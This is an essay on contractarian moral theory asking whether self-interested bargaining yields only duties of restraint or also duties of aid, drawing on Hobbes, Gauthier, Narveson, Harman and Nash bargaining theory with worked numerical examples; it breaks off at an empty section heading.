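# Does bargaining among self-interested agents yield only duties not to interfere?

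## Contractarian bargaining and the two kinds of duty

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would rationally agree to for mutual advantage. It is a branch of social contract theory that concerns people's duties to one another. The broader tradition is better known for the view that governments get their right to rule from the consent of the governed. Thomas Hobbes developed the classic version of contractarianism in the seventeenth century, and the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed the most complete modern version.

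Agents who agree only for their own benefit have an obvious reason to promise not to attack or rob one another, but it is much less obvious that they have a reason to promise help. If they have none, people too weak to offer anything in return have no claim to help. Many critics reject contractarianism on these grounds. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson, a contractarian, thinks that self-interested parties would agree to enforce only restraint, and that they would be right to do so.

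### From Hobbes to Gauthier

The idea is older than Hobbes. In *Contractarianism* (2020), Moehler recounts how Glaucon, in Plato's *Republic*, describes what he takes to be the common opinion about morality. On this view, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and would least like to suffer wrong without redress. They compromise because few of them are strong enough to dominate the rest.

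Hobbes built his version on the same point about strength. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that nature has made people so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Without a government, each person may do whatever he judges useful for staying alive, and so has a right to everything, "even to one another's body", which leaves nobody safe. In the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes proposes that each person lay down his right to all things, on condition that others do so too, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. He calls this mutual transfer of right a contract. It has to be mutual because a person who disarmed alone would make himself prey, and so has no reason to do it.

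According to Hobbes, someone who lays down a right gives the other person no new right, since the other already had a right to everything. The person laying it down "only standeth out of his way." On this account, the first thing people trade in a social contract is their own non-interference.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, recast the story in terms of rational choice theory, the formal study of how agents with given preferences choose. The pieces are easiest to see with numbers. Take two farmers with neighboring fields. If each raids the other's harvest and loses working days to standing guard, each ends the year with 3 sacks of grain. If neither raids, each has 5. The *no-agreement point* is what each party would have if bargaining failed, here 3 sacks apiece. The *cooperative surplus* is what the parties gain together by agreeing, over and above that point: 10 − 6 = 4 sacks.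 Neither farmer will accept terms that leave him with fewer than 3, and any division of the 10 sacks that gives both of them more than 3 makes both better off. (Gauthier would not let raids set the starting point, because his "Lockean proviso" bars anyone from bettering their own position by worsening another's.)

Now suppose that a farmer who raids when his neighbor does not ends with 6 sacks and leaves the neighbor 1. Each farmer does better by raiding whatever the other does, since he gets 6 sacks instead of 5 if the other does not raid, and 3 instead of 1 if the other does. So both raid, and both finish with 3 when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each farmer's choice is the best reply to the other's, yet another outcome would be better for both. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, conceived the task of morality as getting people to that better outcome.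 A rational morality is a set of constraints on the pursuit of one's own ends that people bent on pursuing their own ends would agree to and comply with.

In *No Need for Morality* (1982), Gauthier also argued that such constraints are unnecessary in a perfectly competitive market, where buyers and sellers who look only to their own gain reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This result depends on strict conditions, including that no exchange affects bystanders, and he gave two examples of how that condition fails. A factory owner who vents waste gas into the air makes others bear part of the cost, so the market produces too much pollution. Shipowners who build a lighthouse cannot charge the other ships that steer by it, so the market supplies too few lighthouses. Restraint corrects the first failure, but correcting the second requires people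 to help pay for something, which is more than leaving one another alone. This is still far less than a duty to feed the hungry, since every shipowner who pays also gets to use the light. But Gauthier's basic idea, that morality begins where the pursuit of private gain fails to produce mutual benefit, does not by itself limit the remedy to non-interference.

### Contractarianism and contractualism

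Philosophers now distinguish contractarianism from contractualism, the view that moral rules are those that people regarded as free and equal could justify to one another. Contractarianism goes back to Hobbes and contractualism to Kant. *Contractarianism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon as contractualism's leading modern representatives. Contractualists assume equality at the outset, whereas contractarians must derive any equality from the bargain.

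Rawls builds in equality through the veil of ignorance, behind which parties choose principles of justice without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Gauthier observed that this removes bargaining. Nobody behind the veil can tell himself apart from anybody else, so nobody has an advantage to press, and the agreement can be replaced by a single representative person making a hard decision alone under uncertainty. Gauthier's own parties know their circumstances, their abilities and what they care about, and each adapts his choice to the others' choices as they adapt theirs to his.

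The difference matters greatly for duties of aid. Someone behind a veil of ignorance must allow for the chance of being in need, whereas Gauthier's bargainers already know whether they are poor or sick. Contractualists can therefore derive a duty to help more directly, but they do so by assuming the equal standing of persons, a moral premise that contractarians hope to do without.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains, a contractarian who puts fairness into the starting situation can no longer use the agreement to explain where fairness comes from. If he leaves it out, the parties may settle on what Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage." Moehler tries to avoid both results by defending equal treatment on purely practical grounds. He argues that among people of roughly equal power, rules that some impose on others will not produce stable, mutually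 beneficial cooperation. That seems right, but because the argument assumes rough equality, it gives a strong party little reason to treat a much weaker one as an equal.

### Parties who take no interest in one another

Gauthier assumes that the parties are mutually unconcerned, meaning that they do not care how well the people they deal with fare. He took the idea partly from Rawls, whose parties take no interest in one another's interests, and partly from the economist Philip Wicksteed, who used the word "non-tuism" (from the Latin *tu*, "you") for a narrower condition. Gauthier noted that the market requires only the narrower condition, so a trader may care deeply about his children as long as he does not care about his customer.

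An unconcerned agent need not be selfish. The egoist of Gauthier's 1983 lecture may want anything, including things unrelated to his own comfort, provided that what he wants does not simply depend on what other people want. In *Non-tuism*, Hubin (1991) found several ideas under the one label: indifference to whether others get what they want, indifference to their well-being, and the absence of any desire that concerns other people, such as the desire to earn more than a neighbor. Hubin doubts that Gauthier ever meant anything but the first.

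Gauthier had two reasons to begin with bargainers who, unlike most people, have no affection for one another. First, he wanted moral constraints to bind people even without affection, and an argument that relied on affection could not show that they do. Second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which draws on his work on exploitation, fellow-feeling can lead people to put up with arrangements that would otherwise be too burdensome. Susan Dimock has applied this worry to women, since many cultures train girls to put others' well-being before their own, which makes them easy to take advantage of in bargaining.

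Hubin thinks the assumption defeats Gauthier's purpose, which is to show real people that they have reason to comply with the rules. Real people do care about one another, and it is unclear why they should keep to terms that suit imaginary bargainers who do not. Gauthier made a partial, provisional concession in a 1988 reply to critics, but Hubin argues that he should have dropped the assumption entirely. Moehler, by contrast, allows hatred, spite and envy in his own version of the theory and excludes only genuine concern for others, in order to model the worst conflicts that can arise.

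Gauthier assumes that the bargainers are unconcerned with one another's interests, so kindness can't be their reason for agreeing to a duty of aid. They may still help one another, as a baker who is indifferent to his customers feeds them because they pay. But they would accept a duty to help only if it benefited them.

### Duties not to harm and duties to help

In *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge*, Gilabert (2006) defines a *negative duty*, or duty of restraint, as a duty not to harm another person by depriving him of some good, such as food or bodily safety. A *positive duty*, or duty of aid, is a duty to help another person get or keep such a good. Breaking someone's arm violates a negative duty, and driving an injured person to the hospital fulfills a positive one. Gilabert calls positive duties "basic" when they concern what people need for a minimally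 decent life: food and water, health care, education, housing.

We can also distinguish duties by how they are enforced. Duties of justice are those we have reason to back with law and public force if people will not otherwise fulfill them, and the person owed such a duty has a right to its fulfillment. Duties of virtue are left to conscience, praise and blame. This distinction is different from the one between restraint and aid. Breaking a promise to meet a friend wrongs the friend, but few people want the courts involved.

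Much of the dispute over aid is about whether the state may enforce it. Narveson, as Gilabert reports, thinks that people ought to help others in serious need when the cost is modest, partly because accident and disease can strike anyone. He denies only that the state may compel them to help. Narveson argues that forcing a person to help takes away his choice, whereas his failure to help leaves the needy person no worse off. Gilabert replies that this assumes what Narveson has to prove. People have an interest both in keeping their pretax income and in being rescued from destitution, and a contractarian must show why rational parties would give more weight to the first. The claim that a bargain yields "no duty to help" can therefore mean that the state may not enforce help or, more strongly, that morality does not call for help at all. Narveson makes only the weaker claim.

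Hobbes drew a similar line. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he defined injustice as the failure to perform a covenant and treated gratitude separately, as something owed in return for a free gift. But his laws of nature require more than restraint. The fifth requires people to accommodate themselves to one another, and it condemns anyone who clings to things that are superfluous to himself and necessary to others. His argument is prudential throughout. People will do all they can to get what they need to live, so the hoarder bears the guilt for the war that follows. The founding text of the tradition therefore contains a duty, derived from self-interest, to give way to need. The argument has an obvious limit, since it depends on the needy being able to fight.

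Some duties are hard to classify as positive or negative. Suppose a farmer takes money in winter for grain he will deliver in spring. Delivery helps the buyer get food, so the duty is positive by Gilabert's definition. Hobbes would describe it as restraint, because the farmer has transferred his right to the grain, and keeping it would hinder the buyer from using what the buyer now owns.

A police force raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anyone can fulfill the duty not to assault people by doing nothing, but protecting people from assault takes officers, lawyers and taxes. Gilabert points out that until institutions assign those jobs, nobody in particular owes protection to anybody in particular. Hobbes wrote that people who set up a government also give it the right to raise money for soldiers and to appoint magistrates. Even parties who care only about restraint will therefore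 want some duties to contribute, under which a taxpayer who is in no danger helps pay for the safety of a neighbor who is.

Someone who thinks we have only duties not to interfere can answer both cases. The farmer made a promise, and the taxpayer's money serves to prevent harm. Accepting duties in these cases does not commit anyone to an enforceable duty to help people in severe need when one did not cause their situation and has promised them nothing. Narveson rejects this narrower duty, which Gilabert defends.

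### Content, scope and compliance

Whether self-interested bargaining yields only duties not to interfere involves three questions: what the rules require, whom they protect, and why anyone would follow them. An argument that answers one may not answer the others.

Contractarians disagree about which duties bargaining yields because they disagree about why the parties bargain. Narveson names two motives, fear of what others might do to us and the benefits of working with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that emphasizes fear tends toward libertarianism and limited government, while one that emphasizes cooperation allows more mutual support.

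Who the bargain covers matters for both kinds of duty. Gilabert imagines a rich and strong person facing one who is starving and too weak either to benefit him much or to do him serious harm. The strong person has no evident reason to accept a rule that makes him share his food, or a rule against seizing the weak person's goods if he would gain more by seizing them than by trading. People with nothing to offer or to threaten may thus lose their protection against harm along with their claim to help, a result much worse for them than the one Narveson defends. Hobbes excluded animals for a different reason, which is that they cannot understand or accept a transfer of right and so cannot make a covenant.

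Moehler stresses that a moral theory has to justify rules and also give people sufficient reason to follow them, so compliance is a separate task. Glaucon illustrated the difficulty with a ring that makes its wearer invisible and so able to steal without fear of punishment. Hobbes raised the same doubt through a "fool" who asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives the state of war without allies, and that a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can stay among them only if they misjudge him. Gauthier looked for the answer in what he called constrained maximization, a settled disposition to keep fair agreements with others who are disposed to keep them. Hobbes's reply, at least, gives much less reason for good faith to someone powerful enough to manage without allies.

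## Why self-interested parties agree on restraint more readily than on aid

Narveson's argument for restraint starts from the fact that people want different things and have different moral intuitions. Gilabert presents it as an attempt to break a deadlock over Robert Nozick's work. Nozick, another libertarian philosopher, objected that taxing people to help the needy continually interferes in their lives. Libertarians who follow him find it obvious that nobody may be forced to help unless they caused the harm. Liberals and socialists find it equally obvious that a just society compensates people for bad luck in their natural gifts or social position. Narveson wants a test that doesn't rely on either intuition.

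Narveson's test is mutual advantage. A rule passes if general compliance with it leaves people better off, by their own standards, than they would be without it. He describes such an arrangement as "better for all relevant actors, and no worse for anyone else." Economists call this a Pareto improvement. The strong version requires everyone to gain, while the weak version requires only that someone gains and nobody loses. Gilabert finds that Narveson mostly relies on the strong version but sometimes allows the weak one. The difference hardly matters for compulsory aid. A rule that makes a rich person pay for other people's hospital treatment and get nothing back fails both versions, because the rich person loses.

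Self-interested parties will agree to a rule against violence much more readily than to a rule requiring aid. Nearly everyone can injure someone else and be injured in turn. Violence also stops its victims from living however they want to live, so a monk and a banker both have reason to want it ruled out even if they agree on nothing else. Each gives up the option of attacking other people, which is worth far less to most of us than safety from attack.

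Aid is different because people's needs and means vary so much. One person often needs help and has little to give, while another has plenty to give and rarely needs anything. Under a rule that compels both to help, the second person will probably give more than he ever gets back, so he does better without the rule. Narveson concludes that the interests people share "include substantial freedoms, but not substantial entitlements to others' 'assistance'." Restraint is therefore the one general rule that people may enforce against everyone. Beyond that, they may ask for help, offer a trade, or avoid people whose company does them no good, but they may not extract benefits by force. Any further sharing depends on the market and on goodwill.

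Narveson applies this to world poverty. He thinks the poor have no enforceable claim on the rich unless the rich became rich by theft or fraud. He adds that the world's poor mainly lack technology, and that free trade will do more for them than aid. Gilabert rightly treats these last two claims as empirical and separate from the bargaining argument. Someone could believe that trade does very little for a starving person and still accept that the rich would veto a compulsory duty to feed him.

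### An illustration: Strong and Weak

In an example with made-up numbers, two parties, Strong and Weak, consider two rules, and each can veto either one. Under the first rule, neither attacks the other. Strong avoids losses of 10 from Weak's attacks and gives up gains of 4 from attacking, while Weak avoids losses of 30 and gives up gains of 2. Under the second rule, each must help the other whenever the other is in need. Receiving help is a gain of 20, and giving it is a loss of 2. In any period, Strong needs help with probability 0.01 and Weak with probability 0.2.

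| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint: losses avoided | 10 | 30 |
| Restraint: gains forgone | 4 | 2 |
| **Restraint: net** | **+6** | **+28** |
| Aid: expected value of help received | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Aid: expected cost of helping | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 |
| **Aid: net** | **−0.2** | **+3.98** |

If the parties vote on each rule separately, both accept restraint, but Strong refuses aid. A single vote on both rules together could go differently. Refusing aid is wasteful, since with each act of help the helper would lose 2 and the recipient would gain 20, and the aid rule would leave the two parties 3.78 better off combined. But almost all of that benefit would go to Weak, and Strong is assumed not to care how Weak fares.

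Strong accepts a rule of restraint because it gives up 4 and gains 10. It would expect to give up only a tenth as much under a rule of aid, but it refuses that rule because it would get back only half of what it gives up. The distinction between refraining and helping does not matter to Strong in itself. It accepts only restraint because, with these numbers, it has a good deal to fear from Weak's attacks and very little chance of needing Weak's help.

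### Harman's explanation of an ordinary moral belief

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman used a similar bargain to explain why people already believe that harming is worse than failing to help, whereas Narveson wants to establish which duties people may enforce. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of an essay first published in 1975, Harman describes a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up a sixth and giving them his organs. Most people think that a doctor has a duty to save as many patients as he can, but also that he must not do this. If moral feeling comes from sympathy, this belief is puzzling, because the five deserve as much sympathy as the sixth. Harman also thought that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce, cannot explain it.

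His explanation is that morality comes from a tacit agreement among people with different amounts of power and wealth. The agreement exists as long as each person intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain if everyone tries not to harm anyone, so all of them can accept a strong principle against harm. The rich and strong would resist a principle requiring everyone to do as much as possible for people in need, because they would give most of the help and receive little. People will probably compromise on a weaker principle of aid.

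Harman's bargain produces some duty to help, while Narveson's produces none that anyone may enforce. Harman also said he was explaining this feature of common morality without endorsing it.

The compromise can change. Harman (1983), in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, borrowed David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who adjust to each other until they row at the same rate, usually between the rates each prefers. In the same way, people of unequal power continually adjust how much weight they give to helping compared with not harming. If that is right, the duty to help should become stronger where the people who need help gain power.

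### Would the bargain come out that way?

The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, doubted that bargaining would produce even a weak duty of aid. The rich would often have to give charity and would hardly ever receive it, so self-interested rich people would reject a modest principle as well as a demanding one. The numbers above partly support him. If the aid rule required help only half the times someone needed it, Strong's expected loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but Strong would still refuse because he would still expect to lose.

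But a rule can also be weak in another way. Lomasky ranked aid rules by how large the benefit of help must be, relative to the burden on the helper, before help becomes compulsory. An undemanding rule requires help only when a small effort does a great deal of good, rather than whenever the benefit exceeds the burden. In the illustration, Weak needs help twenty times as often as Strong, so Strong gains from a rule limited to cases in which the benefit is more than twenty times the burden. Suppose that help benefits the recipient by 20 and burdens the helper by only 0.5. Strong then expects to gain 0.2 and lose 0.1, so it votes for the rule. Bargainers could therefore accept a duty of easy rescue, which is close to the weak principle Harman predicted, while rejecting a general duty of charity, provided that the strong have at least some chance of needing rescue themselves.

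Lomasky also reported an objection by Christopher New, who questioned whether everyone gains even from restraint. New imagined a strong but poor man facing a weak but rich one. The rich man would gladly accept a ban on harm, but the poor man would refuse because he has little to fear and could take the other's wealth. In the illustration, if Strong's forgone gains rose from 4 to 12, restraint would leave it 2 worse off, so it would refuse restraint as well as aid. New's case counts against Narveson as well as Harman, because both their arguments require nearly everyone to have more to lose from violence than to gain from it.

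In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, Harman (1980) replied to Lomasky and defended treating the rich and the strong as the same people. "The rich can afford armies," he wrote, a line Lomasky quoted back at him. If wealth buys force, a rich but weak person will soon become strong.

Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, accepted that wealth brings strength but replied that numbers do too. Political theorists since Plato and Aristotle have observed that the poor usually outnumber the rich, and different regimes strike different balances between the two. He concluded that an account that equates strength with wealth cannot explain duties not to harm and duties to aid in general.

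This seems to me a sound objection to any claim that bargaining must produce weak duties of aid. It is a weaker objection to the idea that bargaining shapes those duties, because Harman could say that duties of aid are stronger where the poor are better organized. His 1983 examples of bargaining included political groups that influence legislation. Narveson can adjust his view less easily, since he wants one rule for all human beings. Where the poor are numerous enough to threaten the rich, the rich may find it worthwhile to give aid in exchange for peace. Hobbes gave a similar warning to people who hoard what others need.

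Lomasky also objected that Harman's bargainers are unrealistic. They care only about their own physical and economic well-being, while real people bring affections and moral convictions to any negotiation and try to make the agreement reflect them. This objection is serious for Harman, who claimed to be explaining the morality that people actually hold. Narveson can answer that he is asking what people could accept whatever else they care about, but he then has to show that people who care about the poor would also reject compulsory aid.

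### Which harms the bargain rules out

Harman pointed out that the duty not to harm others covers only certain harms. A shopkeeper who raises his prices, for example, makes his customers worse off without harming them in the relevant sense. Lomasky agreed, and asked why a bargain between rich and poor would produce the list of harms that actual societies prohibit. He doubted that such a bargain would prohibit infanticide, for instance, since infants have nothing to bargain with.

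His best example was Harman's own surgeon. Rich and poor people are about equally likely to have organ failure, so they should find it easier to agree to redistribute organs than to redistribute income. Someone equally likely to be any of the surgeon's six patients survives with probability 5/6 if the surgeon operates and 1/6 if he does not. A bargainer who thinks only of his own survival therefore has a strong reason to permit the operation, even though Harman's theory was supposed to explain why we forbid it.

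Harman's original essay suggests a partial answer. Following Hobbes, he argued that a person can't rationally intend to let others kill him, because he knows he would fight for his life when the time came. An agreement, in Harman's sense, consists of intentions that people really have, so nobody could sincerely agree to lie still for the surgeon. This shows that the sixth patient would resist, but it doesn't explain why everyone else would not agree to hold him down. A better answer might appeal to the fear and expense of living under such a rule, since patients would avoid hospitals and healthy people would hire guards. But then the outcome depends on how great the fear and expense are.

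### Whether unequal power undermines the duty

In his last objection, Lomasky assumed that Harman is right about where our beliefs come from, and that a strong duty not to harm and a weak duty to help were the best terms the poor could get from a very bad bargaining position. Someone who learns this, he argued, will probably become less confident that harming is worse than failing to help. That person has learned only that the rich would not agree to more, which does not make harming any worse. If morality rests on an agreement, it is strange that people should trust morality less once they understand the agreement.

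Harman replied, in a passage Lomasky quoted, "But that would be to assume that moral relativism is false." Harman's relativism holds that an action is wrong only in relation to some agreement, just as a dog is large only in comparison with certain other dogs. A relativist never expected the duty to have a deeper basis, so he loses nothing by learning that it has none. Lomasky objected that this was circular, because Harman had offered relativism as the best explanation of our intuitions about harm and aid and could not then dismiss the intuitions that conflicted with it.

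Lomasky was right about the circularity, but Harman's earlier essay contains a stronger reply. Harman allowed that our moral understanding may include a principle against forcing people in a much inferior position to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. If it does, and some people were forced in that way, the understanding is inconsistent and the parties to it have reason to revise it. His example is a society that accepts slavery but also holds principles that, together with the facts about slaves, condemn it. Similarly, people who discover how unequal the bargain was could conclude that they owe the poor more help, rather than that morality is empty.

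The same objection raises a harder issue for Narveson, because he offers the bargain as a justification. His test is only whether a rule benefits everyone, so for someone who accepts it, the refusal of the strong settles the matter. Someone who doesn't accept it will ask why a person's refusal to help should mean that nobody may make him help. Narveson answers that intuitions conflict and mutual advantage gives everyone a reason. But if Strong vetoes a rule that would have left Weak 3.98 better off, mutual advantage gives Weak a reason to accept the result only if Weak has no better alternative, and that depends on what each party could do without an agreement.

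### Knowing in advance what a rule will cost

Other explanations of the asymmetry do not rely on bargaining. Robert Coburn suggested that natural selection may have favored people who were strongly disposed to avoid harming others but only moderately disposed to help them. Lomasky noted that Coburn had no direct evidence, and that evolution might have worked through implicit bargaining anyway. Lomasky preferred a theory of natural rights in the tradition of John Locke. It holds that each person has his own life to lead, and that harming someone means interfering with that life. He admitted that he had not shown the theory to be true.

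One part of his argument would appeal even to bargainers who do not believe in natural rights. There are a limited number of ways to violate someone's rights, and a careful person can plan his actions to avoid them. But he cannot reliably avoid being in a position to help, because that depends on what other people are trying to do and on what happens to them. A demanding duty of aid could therefore require him to drop his own plans at any moment.

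A self-interested party has good reason to dislike a commitment of unknown size. The illustration leaves this out by giving aid a fixed cost of 2, but a real party asked to help whoever needs it could not know how large the burden would be. Bargainers therefore have a reason to prefer restraint even when they expect to gain a little from aid. This reason applies much less to a fixed annual tax that pays for a hospital, since the taxpayer knows what he owes and can go back to his own business once he has paid it. Gilabert holds that institutions can turn a vague duty to help into definite tasks. That would remove part of the bargainers' objection, but a party that expects to lose even when the burden is fixed would still have reason to object.

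### Paying for police and courts

The illustration has so far left out the cost of protecting people from assault. Narveson leaves open whether protection requires a government, since the parties could hire a third party to act against anyone who breaks the rules. But they would have to pay guards, just as they would have to pay police officers.

Suppose that enforcement costs 10 and the parties split it equally. Strong's gain from restraint falls from 6 to 1 and Weak's from 28 to 23, so both still accept. If enforcement costs 14, Strong refuses an equal split, because its share of 7 would exceed its gain of 6. But restraint is worth 34 to the two together, well above the cost of 14. They can still agree if Strong pays 4 and Weak pays 10, which leaves Strong with 2 and Weak with 18. Even parties who want only mutual restraint therefore have to agree on how to divide the cost of enforcing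 it.

With many parties, the payments will probably have to be compulsory, since protection, like the lighthouse, also benefits those who do not pay. In the equal split of 10, Strong pays 5 toward enforcement, more than twelve times the 0.4 it could expect to spend on helping Weak. Strong agrees to pay for enforcement because restraint might collapse without it, but refuses to help Weak because it expects only 0.2 in return.

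## How the gains are divided, and whether aid can be part of the deal

Strong refused the aid rule because it voted on that rule separately. Negotiators often settle several matters together, and a party may accept a loss on one to secure a bigger gain on another. If Strong has to accept both rules or neither, accepting both leaves it 5.8 better off than no agreement, since it gains 6 from restraint and loses 0.2 on aid.

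Strong could therefore accept the package, though it would prefer restraint alone, while Weak would prefer the package. Both parties do better under either agreement than under none, so Narveson's test of mutual advantage does not determine which one they will reach. Contractarians have turned to bargaining theory for an answer, the part of game theory about how parties divide the gains from an agreement.

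### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured their gains in utility, a number that reflects how strongly someone prefers one prospect to another, including prospects that involve chance. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' utilities under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the no-agreement point. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than no agreement, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one that maximizes

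(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash did not start from this product. He started from four conditions that he thought an agreement between such bargainers should meet:

- Pareto optimality requires that no other available agreement be better for both parties.
- Symmetry requires that the parties gain equally if their positions are interchangeable.
- Scale invariance requires that the outcome stay the same if we multiply all of one party's utilities by the same positive number.
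- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that, if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the no-agreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can then give the parties more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of (1, 1), which Nash also counts as an available agreement, would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) at the middle of its outer edge. If everything in the square were available, Pareto optimality and symmetry would select (1, 1). By the last condition, (1, 1) must still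 be selected when only the original agreements are available.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a condition of individual rationality, which concerns each party's gain over the status quo, can replace Pareto optimality without changing the result. This brings Nash's solution close to Narveson's starting point, since Narveson also asks whether each party gains. But Narveson has no counterpart to Nash's other three conditions, which largely determine which agreement is chosen from those that benefit everyone.

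### Gauthier's minimax relative concession

Gauthier thought that bargainers compare what each of them gives up. Each party first claims the most it could gain from any agreement the other could accept, and then both retreat from their claims until they can agree. A party's relative concession is the share of its claim that it abandons:

(largest possible gain − actual gain) ÷ largest possible gain.

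A party's actual gain and its largest possible gain are both measured from the no-agreement point. Its relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it could have got, and 1 if it gains nothing. Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, selects the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that a bargainer who finds her own concession reasonable compared with other people's will both accept the agreement and keep it.

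With two parties, Gauthier's rule gives the same result as a solution economists already knew. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a set of four conditions different from Nash's also leads to a single solution, which differs from his. Their solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Gauthier found cases with three or more parties in which his rule and theirs diverge.

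The choice between Nash's and Gauthier's solutions involves a trade-off. Under Nash's solution, adding new options that are all good for one party can, oddly, leave that party with less. This cannot happen under Gauthier's, but his rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an option that nobody adopts can still raise someone's opening claim.

Gauthier later restated the rule in terms of gains. A party's proportionate gain is its actual gain divided by its largest possible gain, and *maximin proportionate gain* selects the agreement in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. Since a proportionate gain is 1 minus a relative concession, both versions select the same agreement. But Gauthier changed his justification. By 2013 he described the parties as cooperators who refuse to settle for an outcome when another would benefit someone at no one's expense,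 and no longer as maximizers who bargain. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with him that the orthodox theory of rational choice cannot justify the principle.

### Restraint and aid as one package

Strong and Weak can now choose between two agreements, with the payoffs from the earlier illustration. At the no-agreement point, (0, 0), each goes on attacking the other. Aid without restraint is not an option because Strong would lose by it.

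| | Restraint alone | Restraint with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Strong's gain | 6 | 5.8 |
| Weak's gain | 28 | 31.98 |
| **Nash product** | **168** | **185.5** |
| Strong's relative concession | 0 | 0.03 |
| Weak's relative concession | 0.12 | 0 |
| **Largest relative concession** | **0.12** | **0.03** |

Nash's solution and Gauthier's rule both select the package that includes aid. Strong gives up a thirtieth of its possible gain by agreeing to give aid, while Weak would give up about an eighth of its own by going without it. Two parties who care nothing for each other can therefore agree to a duty to help, which Strong accepts as part of what it gives in exchange for Weak's restraint.

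An example of Nash's works the same way. Bill and Jack barter without money, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Bill would not give it away by itself, but he includes it in a trade that leaves him 12 better off and Jack 5 better off.

The agreement between the two rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nash's comparison of products and Gauthier's comparison of relative concessions always give the same answer when there are only two options and each party prefers a different one. The rules can differ once the parties may use lotteries. Nash's rule still selects the package for certain, but Gauthier's selects a lottery with a 79 percent chance of the package and a 21 percent chance of restraint alone, which equalizes the relative concessions at about 0.026. In practice, this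 could be a rule that requires help in roughly four emergencies out of five.

If the parties voted on the aid rule separately, Strong would accept it only if the helper lost less than 1 with each act of help, instead of the 2 assumed so far. As part of the package, the rule survives until that loss reaches about 4.7. A rule that maximized the parties' combined gains would require help whenever the helper's loss was below 20, which is what the help is worth to the recipient. The bargain thus produces something like the compromise Harman expected, a duty stronger than Strong would choose for its own protection but much weaker than a utilitarian would want.

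The duty also depends on how much harm Weak can do. In the example, Strong would lose 10 from Weak's attacks. If it would lose only 5, Strong would gain 1 from restraint alone and 0.8 from the package of restraint and aid. The Nash products would be 28 and about 25.6, so the bargain would not include aid. The package has the higher product only if Strong would lose more than about 5.6. If Strong would lose less than 4, it would refuse even restraint, because it could gain 4 by attacking. With these numbers, Narveson's result of restraint without aid appears only when Strong's loss would be between 4 and about 5.6.

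### What happens if Weak can pay

So far Strong and Weak can choose only between whole rules. Nash showed that when bargainers can also pay each other, and money is a good measure of their utility, both end up with the same profit. If the figures in the table are sums of money, the package is worth 37.78 in total, and Weak would have to pay Strong 13.09 for each to end with 18.89.

Aid remains in the deal, since it adds 3.78 to the total, and Strong now positively wants it. But Weak pays for it. Without the aid rule the parties would have 34 to share, and Weak would pay 11, so the help costs it an extra 2.09. That looks more like an insurance premium than a claim on the strong, and the other 11 looks like tribute. (Gauthier's proviso is meant to prevent such payments.)

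This makes the package result less comforting. Weak does well partly because the menu does not let Strong charge for peace. People in severe need often have little money, which protects them from paying tribute but also means they cannot buy help.

### Whether Weak can hold out for aid

Weak gets aid by refusing to agree to restraint without it. Suppose Strong replies that it will accept restraint and nothing more. Weak then gets 28 if it accepts and 0 if it carries out its threat to refuse. If Strong can make this its final offer and walk away, Weak will accept restraint alone.

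Strong's own threat is no more credible. If Weak can make the final offer and proposes the package, Strong must choose between 5.8 and 0, and would be foolish to return to fighting over 0.2. In both cases, the outcome depends on who can commit to making the final offer. Formal models of haggling give little help here because the parties are bargaining over two whole rules, which are not infinitely divisible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most influential models, in which the parties make alternating offers, give a definite result only when two parties divide something that is.

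Suppose instead that neither party can commit, and that holding out risks collapsing the talks. Weak does better by insisting on the package than by giving in, as long as it thinks the risk is below 3.98/31.98, or about 12 percent. Strong does better by insisting on restraint alone only if the risk is below 0.2/6, or about 3 percent. These fractions are the relative concessions from the table. Strong might therefore yield first, even though Weak has far more to lose, because by holding out Strong would risk a gain of 5.8 to get another 0.2.

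The figures stand for utilities, so they already include each party's attitude to risk. If they stood for sacks of grain, a cautious Weak might settle for less. In Rasmusen's (2020) model in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, players choose how tough to be, more toughness always brings more risk of breakdown, and the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. Poverty may well make people more cautious, since a failed negotiation can leave them without food. If so, Weak would find it harder to hold out than the table implies.

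### Whether Strong can insist on separate votes

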